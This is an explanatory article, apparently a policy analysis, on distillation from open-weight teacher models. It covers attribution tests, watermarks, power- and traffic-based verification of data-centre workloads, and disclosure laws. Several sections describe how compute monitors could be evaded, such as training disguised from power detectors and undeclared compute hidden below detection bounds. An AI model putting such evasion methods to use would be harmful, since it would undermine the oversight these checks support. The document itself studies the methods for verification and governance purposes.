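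Agentic data also requires environments where the model can carry out each task, such as a copy of a software project with its tests. Building and running thousands of these takes engineers and ordinary processors, which the chip counts above don't include. A developer needs the environments whichever model does the tasks, so using the closed API doesn't avoid these requirements.

The calculations also cover only the volume of text. If the open-weight teacher is weak in a skill, ten times as much of its text might still be less useful than Claude's.

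The most serious omission for Chinese developers is the scarcity of chips. Interconnects describes Moonshot as "GPU-limited", and demand for K3 was so high after its release that the company had to stop taking new subscribers. Older chips don't help much with K3. Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's Hopper generation, including the H100, H200 and H800, struggles to serve it for long agentic tasks. If Moonshot used 600 newer chips to generate data, it couldn't use them for customers or training.

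Interconnects also notes that Chinese developers have had fewer users to serve than American ones, which leaves a larger share of their computing power free for training. Alibaba, which has a cloud business, could probably spare a few hundred chips for three months, but a smaller company might have to delay a training run to do the same.

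## Tests on the finished model when the teacher was open-weight

A developer that generates its training data in-house creates no traffic for a provider to inspect, but the student still picks up some of its teacher's style. Most models have a recognisable style. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues examined 200 answers to maths problems from each of several models. Llama 3.3 70B used numbered "Step" headings in all 200, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of its answers. Someone who examines the student might therefore be able to identify the teacher even if no provider observed it being used.

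### Comparing candidate teachers

An auditor could collect answers from several candidate teachers and check which answers the student finds most predictable. This works badly, because some models simply write more predictable text than others. Rawat and colleagues get around the problem by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself, which they call the reference. Each candidate teacher *T* gets a score:

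score(*T*) = reference's loss on *T*'s answers − student's loss on *T*'s answers

The loss is the average of −log *p* per token, as in SFT. Suppose the candidates are Kimi and Qwen. The reference has a loss of 1.1 on Kimi's answers and 0.7 on Qwen's, and the student has losses of 0.8 and 0.6. The student's loss is still lower on Qwen's answers, but Kimi's score, the reference's loss minus the student's, is 0.3, and Qwen's is only 0.1. Training has moved the student further towards Kimi, so Kimi is the more likely teacher.

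The auditor can run the test without the developer's prompts. It worked with coding problems even on students trained on maths. It requires the probabilities that the student and the reference assign to text another model wrote. Closed APIs don't normally return these, so in practice the student has to be open-weight, and an earlier version of it has to be available too.

To test the method, Rawat and colleagues trained 24 small student models, each on about 1,000 answers from Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.3 70B or gpt-oss-120b, and kept the 19 that improved. They also tested seven public models trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1: the six R1-Distill models and s1.1-32B. All four teachers are open-weight.

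| Task | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Pick the teacher of a small student from 4 candidates | 19 of 19 |
| The same, without the reference | 2 of 19 |
| Pick the teacher of a public student from 10 candidates | 7 of 7 |
| The same, using R1's final answers without its reasoning | 0 of 7 |
| Pick the teacher when the developer had used an unusual prompt format | 2 of 4 |
| Decide whether the teacher is among the candidates at all, for a familiar teacher | 63 of 76 |
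| The same, for an unfamiliar teacher | 46 of 76 |

The result without R1's reasoning is worse than guessing, since the method picked the wrong teacher every time. Since closed models usually hide their full reasoning, the method suits open-weight teachers better than it suits the models whose makers are most worried about distillation. (One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the work.)

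Picking the most likely teacher from a list of candidates is easier than deciding whether any of them was the teacher. To decide that, Rawat and colleagues check whether the top score exceeds the second-highest by more than a threshold, which they set using students whose teachers they know. This worked fairly well on new students of the same teachers. On students of a new teacher, it got 46 of 76 decisions right, while random guessing would get 38. When they removed the real teacher from the list, the method wrongly identified another candidate as the teacher for 5 of the 19 students.

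When Rawat and colleagues set the threshold using the small students, they got only 15 of 28 decisions right on the public models. Using the other public students of R1 instead raised that to 26. An auditor investigating a secret teacher may have no such students to set a threshold with.

The method's success also depends on the reference model. For Llama students that had learned from gpt-oss-120b, it failed completely when the reference was a base model instead of an instruction-tuned one. The experiments also mostly cover a single teacher used in the last stage of training. Nemotron 3 Ultra is a much harder case because it learned from several teachers and then went through RL and merging.

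Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, identify a student's teacher without needing an earlier version of the student. They use the student's weights to create artificial inputs, give these to the student and each candidate teacher, and pick the teacher whose outputs best match the student's. The method needs only API access to the teacher. They report accuracy gains of 71.2% over the strongest alternatives on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and 20% on text-to-image models. But they didn't test any language models. Their image classifiers also return a probability for every category, whereas a closed language model usually returns only text.

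### Students that have had more training

Developers rarely release a model straight after SFT. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues examined how later training affects attribution. They tested Rawat and colleagues' method on twelve public models that other groups had made by further training two of the R1-Distill models, mostly with RL. On maths problems, the method identified R1 as the teacher for all twelve when the original Qwen model was the reference. It did so for only three when the R1-Distill model was the reference, because most of R1's influence was already in the reference. On two sets of ordinary conversation prompts, it identified R1 for none of the twelve on one set and four on the other, even with the original Qwen model as the reference.

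Jang and colleagues' own method needs only text, so an auditor could use it on a closed student. It labels each word with its part of speech, counts sequences of three to five labels, and checks whether the student is unusually similar to one candidate teacher, allowing for how similar the candidates are to each other. It identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve models on all four sets of prompts.

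That result is impressive, but all twelve models derive from the same teacher, which has a very distinctive way of reasoning. Jang and colleagues also found that further SFT could make an earlier teacher impossible to identify with the methods they tried. They conclude that failing to detect a teacher doesn't show that the developer didn't use it.

A company can make its model easier to trace by using a secret key to steer the choice between likely tokens, which leaves a mark in the text. Students trained on that text can inherit the mark. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) detected up to 79% of 1,200 students from their text, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With a looser limit of 5%, they still detected every student they tested after further RL, but only 3% to 33% after further SFT. A test that used the students' weights and the original training text still found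 the mark in at least 92% of the students after SFT. These marks don't help much with an open-weight teacher, because whoever runs the weights also controls how the program picks tokens and can leave the key out. The fingerprint proposed in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation, since the model's owner adds it while generating the text. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) shows that a mark can reach a student even when the teacher only gives scores, but leaves building the mark into the teacher's weights to future work.

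### Second-hand distillation

Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model partly on a closed model's answers and publishes the weights. A start-up then runs the open-weight model in-house and trains a student on its output. The student may pick up some of the closed model's style even though the start-up never queried the closed model.

An auditor now scores the student with the reference method. The numbers here are invented:

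| How the start-up trained its student | Closed model | Open-weight model | Unrelated model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the open-weight model's output | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| On the closed model's output | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| On the closed model's output, when the auditor can't get its reasoning | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

If the auditor leaves the open-weight model off the list, the closed model ranks first in every row, and the start-up wrongly appears to have used the closed model's API. Adding the open-weight model corrects this mistake, but when the closed model's reasoning is hidden, the closed model's score drops, and a start-up that did use the API can appear to have used the open-weight model instead.

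The two scores may also be too close to tell apart. Jang and colleagues identified the exact teacher far less often when the list of candidates included close relatives.

The list of candidates also matters for other methods. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, fine-tune a language model to imitate each of several model families, then check which imitation best predicts a text. Their method identified the known teacher of every distilled model they tried. Their main benchmark covers GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. If an auditor compared a model distilled from Kimi with only those five families, one of them would still come out closest.

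Better evidence could show whether the developer used the open-weight model or the closed model's API. The open-weight model will have some habits from its other training data and its own RL that the closed model lacks. If the student shares them, its developer probably used the open-weight model, though it may have used both. The developer's saved datasets and server logs would be more direct evidence. A provider's records of the developer's accounts could be evidence that it used the API.

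Release dates can rule out a suspected distillation route, but they don't for QwQ-32B. Alibaba's Qwen team released a preview of the model in November 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the final QwQ-32B followed in March. Rawat and colleagues used the preview as the reference for the final version, and R1 scored well above every other candidate teacher. Because R1 came out between the two versions, it's plausible that Qwen trained on its output, but a common source is also possible.

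The results for gpt-oss show how badly a common source can mislead the test. Rawat and colleagues had no suitable earlier version of gpt-oss, so they used GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. R1 and the QwQ preview scored highest. Both may have learned from OpenAI's closed o1, which is also a plausible teacher for gpt-oss, so the three could resemble each other because they all resemble o1. The scores therefore don't establish that OpenAI distilled Chinese models. The test gave o1 itself a low score, but it underrates o1 because its reasoning is hidden.

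Rawat and colleagues also looked for a more specific trace of o1, which uses unusual characters more often than most models. They scored its answers once as written and once with plain codes in place of those characters. Students that had learned from o1 favoured the original version by 0.06 to 0.07, and models with no known link to o1 by 0.04 at most. The gap was 0.94 for R1 and 0.83 for gpt-oss-120b. These gaps are suspicious because they are more than ten times as large as those of o1's actual students, and the old reference models may account for part of them. Rawat and colleagues treat all of these case studies as preliminary. If R1 did learn from o1, though, every model that learned from R1 also learned indirectly from o1.

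What a model calls itself doesn't settle the question either. According to the LessWrong post *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, Kimi K3 sometimes calls itself Claude when asked in English, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes calls itself DeepSeek when asked in Chinese. The post describes an experiment in which open models were trained on GPT-4o's or Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 1,000 everyday questions. The training data contained no names of models or companies, yet the students often began to identify as GPT or Claude. A student of K3 might therefore call itself Claude even if its developer never used Claude.

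### Following the documents

Published documents can sometimes show the route from teacher to student when a test on the student can't. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) introduces an AI system that reads papers, model pages and code to trace which models and datasets a release depends on. For four well-documented releases, it found 1,060 links that a second model could verify, in chains up to eight steps long.

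One of the four is DR Tulu, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its main paper says that OpenAI's models generated the training data. An appendix mentions data from ScholarQA, another of the institute's tools, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. Claude therefore probably wrote some of the data, although the main paper doesn't mention this.

Llama also indirectly influenced SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face. A Llama model rated how educational web pages were, and a classifier trained on those ratings helped choose maths pages for SmolLM3's training. Llama didn't write the pages, so a test of writing style would probably miss its role. Other kinds of grading and filtering may leave just as little trace in a student's style.

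Adhikesaven and colleagues can trace only what developers disclose, so there may be more links than they found. Even the models' developers did not know about some of the links they did find.

### The dispute about open-weight teachers

Some people see open-weight models as a way to pass on the capabilities of closed models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an article by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes a chain in which Chinese developers allegedly extract capabilities from Western closed models and release open-weight models, which Western developers then lawfully use to train their own. Its example is Inkling, which learned partly from Kimi. The firm complains that American companies have no lawful way to learn directly from the best American models.

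The same chain can also be a reason to protect closed APIs more strictly. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's output, as the US agencies allege, then some of Claude's abilities are now available to anyone who downloads K3. In that case, keeping Claude's answers from Moonshot would have limited both K3 and the developers who later use it as a teacher. Anthropic can't see a developer running K3 in-house, but its defences could still affect how good that developer's next open-weight teacher is.

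Lambert disagrees that open-weight models are just "distillation washing". He argues that the best of them are now strong enough that developers don't need the Claude or GPT APIs, and that nobody can easily say which teacher a model's abilities came from. He also suggests that open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them.

*The distillation panic*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes a hypothetical developer who uses GPT to write data for a small model that converts PDFs to clean text, then uses that small model to prepare a much larger training set. GPT contributed to the result, but it would be hard to say how much. IDC's *In Defense of Open Models* (2026) adds that similar behaviour doesn't by itself prove improper extraction, since an open model may owe its abilities to public research, open datasets or more efficient training.

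The two sides mainly disagree about how much of an open teacher's ability came from closed models. Sequoia Capital itself says that distillation doesn't explain all of China's lead in open models. The contribution probably varies by skill, as the value of SFT data does. Suppose K3 scores 60 on some test but would have scored 50 without Claude's data. Keeping that data from K3 would have lowered its students' scores by at most part of those 10 points, because they could still have learned what K3 learned from other sources.

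Better API defences can't weaken K3, because its weights are already public, though they might weaken the next open-weight teacher. Moonshot and others can also use K3 to generate data for its successors. The case for guarding APIs to limit open teachers therefore weakens as open models improve, though it still partly holds for skills where closed models are far ahead.

Lambert is right that ambiguity makes an accusation harder to prove. But a method that can't tell the two routes apart also can't show that the accused developer took the lawful one.

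### What a positive result proves

A convincing match shows that text from the named model, or from a close relative, went into the student's training, but not how much. In one experiment, Rawat and colleagues' method ranked the right teacher first after a student had trained on only 32 examples. A match with K3 could therefore come from training on a few dozen answers or on several billion tokens.

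The match in style doesn't show where the teacher ran, because the same weights produce the same style of text on Moonshot's API, another company's servers or the developer's own chips. The developer may also have downloaded text that someone else had already generated.

The match also does not show whether anyone broke a rule. The terms can vary with the host, as they do for Kimi, and even downloaded weights can come with restrictions on their output. The Llama 3 licence, which Adhikesaven and colleagues quote, forbids using Llama's output to improve any large language model outside the Llama 3 family. To find out whether the use was allowed, an investigator would need to know which model the developer used, where it got the output and what terms it accepted.

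## What hardware, cloud records and disclosure rules could show

Some information about how a developer made its training data exists outside the developer's own files. Companies that host open-weight models have logs, cloud companies have billing records, and inspectors could measure what the chips are doing. Regulators can also require developers to disclose how they made the data.

### Hosts and cloud companies

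A company that hosts Kimi K3 could search its customers' prompts for the patterns Anthropic looks for, but no such host appears to have published any findings. Hosts have little reason to look, since a distiller pays for every token like any other customer. OpenRouter marks which models' outputs customers may use for training, but these labels don't detect distillation. Some hosts also promise not to store prompts, so they would have none to search later.

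In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI urge American AI companies to "correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms, and API aggregators". Doing so could expose a developer that spreads its use of Claude across several services. Hosts of open weights could share their records too, but they would need a reason to treat training on K3's answers as suspicious.

A cloud company can use its billing and load records to estimate the most text a customer could have generated. At the average speed of DeepSeek's 2025 system, about 1,070 tokens per second per chip, 100 chips could generate about 280 billion tokens in 30 days. But the bill would be the same if the customer had spent the month answering its own users' questions.

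The cloud company's records are also less useful when it knows little about the customer. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. More than a year later, it had not finalized the rule. Under the proposal, a foreign developer that rented chips to run K3 would have had to identify itself, but the cloud company would have had to report only training.

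A developer that owns its chips doesn't need a cloud company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that financial regulation works through banks, while computing on a company's own premises passes through no intermediary.

### Proposals for verifying agreements

Several proposals would let outsiders check what happens on privately owned hardware. The most detailed overview is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. In their framework, the developer declares its data centres and how it uses them, and an inspector then confirms four things:

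1. The declared work ran as described.
2. The declared work follows the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. The developer has no large undeclared data centres.

A registry of AI chips would help with the fourth by letting inspectors check whether each chip is where its owner says it is. For the rest, Baker and colleagues describe security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. They also propose whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. The methods that rely on people could start fairly soon, but many of the technical ones didn't exist in 2025 or hadn't faced serious attempts to defeat them.

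The framework applies only when someone uses thousands of high-end chips over several months. Baker and colleagues set the threshold that high partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. Much data generation would fall below it, since matching even Alibaba's campaign might take only a few hundred chips.

A bigger problem is that an agreement might allow data generation. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that would keep all large clusters in monitored data centres, track new chips and limit training, but still permit inference (running a trained model) on existing systems. A developer could truthfully declare that it was running inference with K3, and inspectors could confirm all four points, even if every answer went into a training set.

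The paper proposes also monitoring inference if catastrophically dangerous models appear. Inspectors would then either look for prohibited kinds of work, including AI research, or confirm that the chips ran only approved models. The second check wouldn't stop a developer from generating training data with an approved model.

### What power measurements can tell

Training and inference use a chip differently. In a training step, the model processes some text, the program works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and an "optimiser update" changes the parameters. Inference only involves processing the text. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power use dips recognisably during it.

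Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and took recordings while the GPU ran 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, instead used readings from the chip's own sensors. These readings are easier to collect, but the operator controls the software that reports them.

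Both of these methods learn from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only the permitted work, inference and idling, and then looked for anything that differed. This method needs no examples of training, but inspectors have to be sure their recordings include all the permitted work and nothing else.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one power meter for a whole facility would be enough to detect training, since inspectors may not be able to put a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results roughly once a second, which produces a rhythm in the facility's power use. The test used simulated power data because facility-scale measurements are proprietary.

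| Test | What it measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors on nine types of chip | 98% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one H200, in five-second recordings | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
| Kimpson | Current to one H200, over 23.4 hours | Flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods of training |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a data centre | Detected at least 96% of training runs, with 1% false alarms |

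Gargiulo and Kulp's method detects training somewhat less reliably when the operator tries to disguise it. It still caught at least 99% of cases for three of the four disguises tested. For the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, or at least 98% with an extra test for the optimiser update. The four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

None of these experiments tried to identify what inference was being used for. K3 performs the same kind of calculations whether its answer goes to a customer or into a training set, so the power reading for a single answer could not be used to tell the two apart.

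Bulk data generation might load a server differently from customer service, since it can keep the server equally busy day and night. Kimpson and colleagues note that their detector might even classify large offline batches of prompts, such as a bulk evaluation, as training. But a company summarising ten million documents for a client would produce much the same pattern, so an unusual load could give inspectors a reason to ask questions but wouldn't show what the text was for.

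Reinforcement learning is a mixed case because the model generates a batch of attempts before each update to its parameters. A sensor near the chips that do the updates could recognise this work as training. The attempts often come from separate servers, though, and those would look like they were running ordinary inference.

Power use is also a poor guide to how much computing a chip has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from this equation:

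power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A meter shows only the total. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so 100 watts of computing could mean 50 trillion operations a second at 2 picojoules each or 100 trillion at 1 picojoule. (A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.)

They measured this range on Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much undeclared work a power reading could miss. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times what the chip could do in its declared number format, so the reading put almost no limit on hidden work. With much more information, including the ability to re-run the declared work under observed conditions, they reduced the figure to 0.059. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, about 590 chips' worth of undeclared computing could still go undetected, roughly what it would take to match Alibaba's peak rate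 on long agentic prompts.

### Following the text

Some proposals are based on the data moving between chips instead of the power they use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) considers capping the speed of the connections between chips. Large training runs need fast connections to combine results from many chips, while inference can manage with slower ones. The cap could therefore block a large training run while allowing inference, but it would also allow data generation, which is a form of inference.

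Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording everything that enters and leaves a data centre. Their device would compute hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. The inspector would keep the hashes, and the developer would keep the data. Later, the inspector would pick some hashes at random, and the developer would have to produce the matching data.

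A fairly small sample can expose widespread misreporting. If a fraction *p* of the records are false and the inspector checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If one in every 1,000 records is false, checking 3,200 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are in total. The device is only a design so far. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much to develop as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

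An inspector might also want to confirm that K3 wrote a given answer. The inspector could give K3 the same prompt again, but chips round their results, and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Small differences like this can eventually change a word in the new answer.

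*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that the differences are usually predictable. Two common serving programs gave identical results when the hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests stayed the same, except in a few specialised routines for compressed models. Cankaya also wrote a program that exactly reproduced the calculations of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. An inspector could therefore re-run a sample of declared work and expect an exact match.

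A match would show that K3 wrote a particular solution, but not what happened to it afterwards. Inspectors would also need a record of the data used in later training runs. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a way for a developer to prove which data it trained a model on while revealing very little of it. If the hash of K3's solution appeared in both records, inspectors would know that the solution had been used for training. Developers normally clean and reformat text before training, which changes the hash, so the records would have to cover those steps too.

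Nobody seems to have built such a system. The closest plan is *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing a system that would record network traffic and examine samples of it in a sealed facility. According to the draft, knowing the split between training and inference isn't enough to enforce many plausible rules, and the hardest violation to detect is running an approved model for a forbidden purpose. If an agreement banned undeclared data generation, running K3 to write training examples without declaring it would be a violation of that kind.

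Software in the sealed facility could read the prompts and report only whether they broke a rule. This would give inspectors indirect access to the text that an API provider sees today. Like the provider, they couldn't tell who sent a single maths problem by reading it, so they would also need to know who received the answers.

Employees may be a simpler source, since the people who set up the job know what the text is for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check on AI research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Training code could be especially useful because it must specify which data to load. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but say that how well they work depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal those people are. Generating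 a dataset may take only a few people, so such programmes could work less well here than for a large pretraining run.

Inspectors could also ask about the data when they examine the student's training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty under which inspectors check that permitted medium-scale training uses only approved methods. If the rules on methods covered synthetic data, the developer would have to explain where its dataset came from.

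### Rules that make developers tell

Disclosure rules don't depend on detecting the teacher at work, so they can cover a self-hosted teacher as easily as a closed API.

The most direct disclosure rule is in the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers who put a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training data. The summary follows a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Developers have to state whether they generated synthetic data for training, or had someone else do it, and the template mentions distillation specifically. They also have to name any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data. A developer that ran K3 in its own data centre to generate training data would therefore have to name K3. It wouldn't have to disclose where K3 ran or how many tokens K3 generated, and a model that the developer keeps for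 internal use may not need a summary.

The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers and, since August 2026, fine them. It could ask for the records behind a summary, but it has no independent record of what a self-hosted teacher generated. It might compare the summary with a technical report or a whistleblower's account, or test the student's style.

The AI Act also addresses synthetic data in a recital, which guides how to interpret the law. The recital counts the computing power used to generate synthetic data towards the total used to train a model, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines take the same approach.

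In practice, the generated data adds little to the total. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and K3 has 104 billion of these. The 755 billion tokens in the earlier estimate for Alibaba's campaign would take

2 × 104 billion × 755 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ operations

or 1.6% of the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Including prompts of the length DeepSeek's users sent would raise that to about 7%. The rule covers self-hosted generation, but even a very large dataset would rarely push a student over the threshold unless its other training had already brought it close.

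California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect in January 2026 and requires less. Developers must publish a general description of their training data, including whether they used synthetic data. They may explain what the synthetic data was for, but they don't have to name the model that generated it. Thinking Machines Lab's documentation has one sentence on synthetic data, which seems to be all the law requires. The law doesn't assign any agency to check the disclosures.

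New York came close to regulating distillation. The original RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, covered "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), it also covered models distilled from them if the computing for distillation cost more than $5 million. The clause would have applied wherever the teacher model ran.

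Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the state then dropped the distillation clause from the law but kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The original clause would probably have missed most students of open-weight teachers anyway. At the usual six operations per active parameter per token, K3 would have had to pretrain on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. That is eight times what NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Ultra, so K3 may well not have counted as a frontier model. The $5 million minimum was also high for data generation, since a developer could produce 755 billion tokens with K3 on its own chips for roughly $2 million.

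| Rule | Does it cover a self-hosted teacher? | Who could check the answer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU summary of training data | Yes, and it asks for the teacher's name if the model is on the market | The AI Office, using the developer's documents |
| EU count of training compute | Yes, but the addition is usually small | The AI Office, using the developer's estimates |
| California's training-data law | Only by asking whether the developer used synthetic data | No agency named in the law |
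| New York's original distillation clause | Yes, if the teacher was a frontier model and the computing cost enough | No one, since the state removed the clause |

### What these measures would cost

Checking where text goes requires much more sensitive information than measuring power does. Prompts and datasets reveal what a developer is working on, and its training methods may be more useful to a rival than any single answer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data centre that both sides have verified, where software could examine confidential data without showing it to either side's inspectors. This would reduce the exposure of trade secrets, but nobody has yet built a facility for this purpose, and companies would have to trust it.

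Customers would bear some of the risk too, because the proposal from Cankaya and colleagues requires the developer to keep the traffic for as long as the agreement specifies, including private conversations that it might otherwise delete. Privacy is likely to be a bigger objection than the price of storage. Cankaya and colleagues assume about 200 bytes of packaging for each token a service streams to a customer. At that size, the 168 billion tokens that DeepSeek's models wrote in a day would take up about 34 terabytes, or 12,000 over a year. If disk space cost $20 per terabyte, a year's storage would cost about $250,000, less than 1% of what DeepSeek's serving hardware cost to run.

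Most people wouldn't have to register their own computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that rules could target specialised chips like the H100, which it prices at $40,000, and leave phones and laptops alone. Small chips are poor substitutes in large training runs, and the biggest decentralised run it cites was about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model's training. Data generation is easier to divide because each machine can work on its own prompts, and Prime Intellect's volunteers generated some of their data on consumer graphics cards. A rule covering all data generation would have to cover such machines too, making it far more intrusive than a registry of data-centre chips.

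Governments could instead restrict the open-weight teachers. They can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, but they could stop hosts from offering K3 or forbid companies to use it. Those rules would mostly affect developers who obey them and disclose their teachers. If the United States banned Chinese open-weight models, for example, Thinking Machines would lose the kind of teacher it used for Inkling and NVIDIA would lose several of the teachers behind Nemotron, while Moonshot would still have K3.

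Limits on future releases could do more, because an old teacher becomes less useful as the best models improve. They would also restore some oversight, since a developer who wanted to use the next Kimi as a teacher would have to buy its answers, and Moonshot would see the prompts. But the limits would need the cooperation of the countries where the developers are based, and small companies and university researchers would lose access to new models that they can study and modify.
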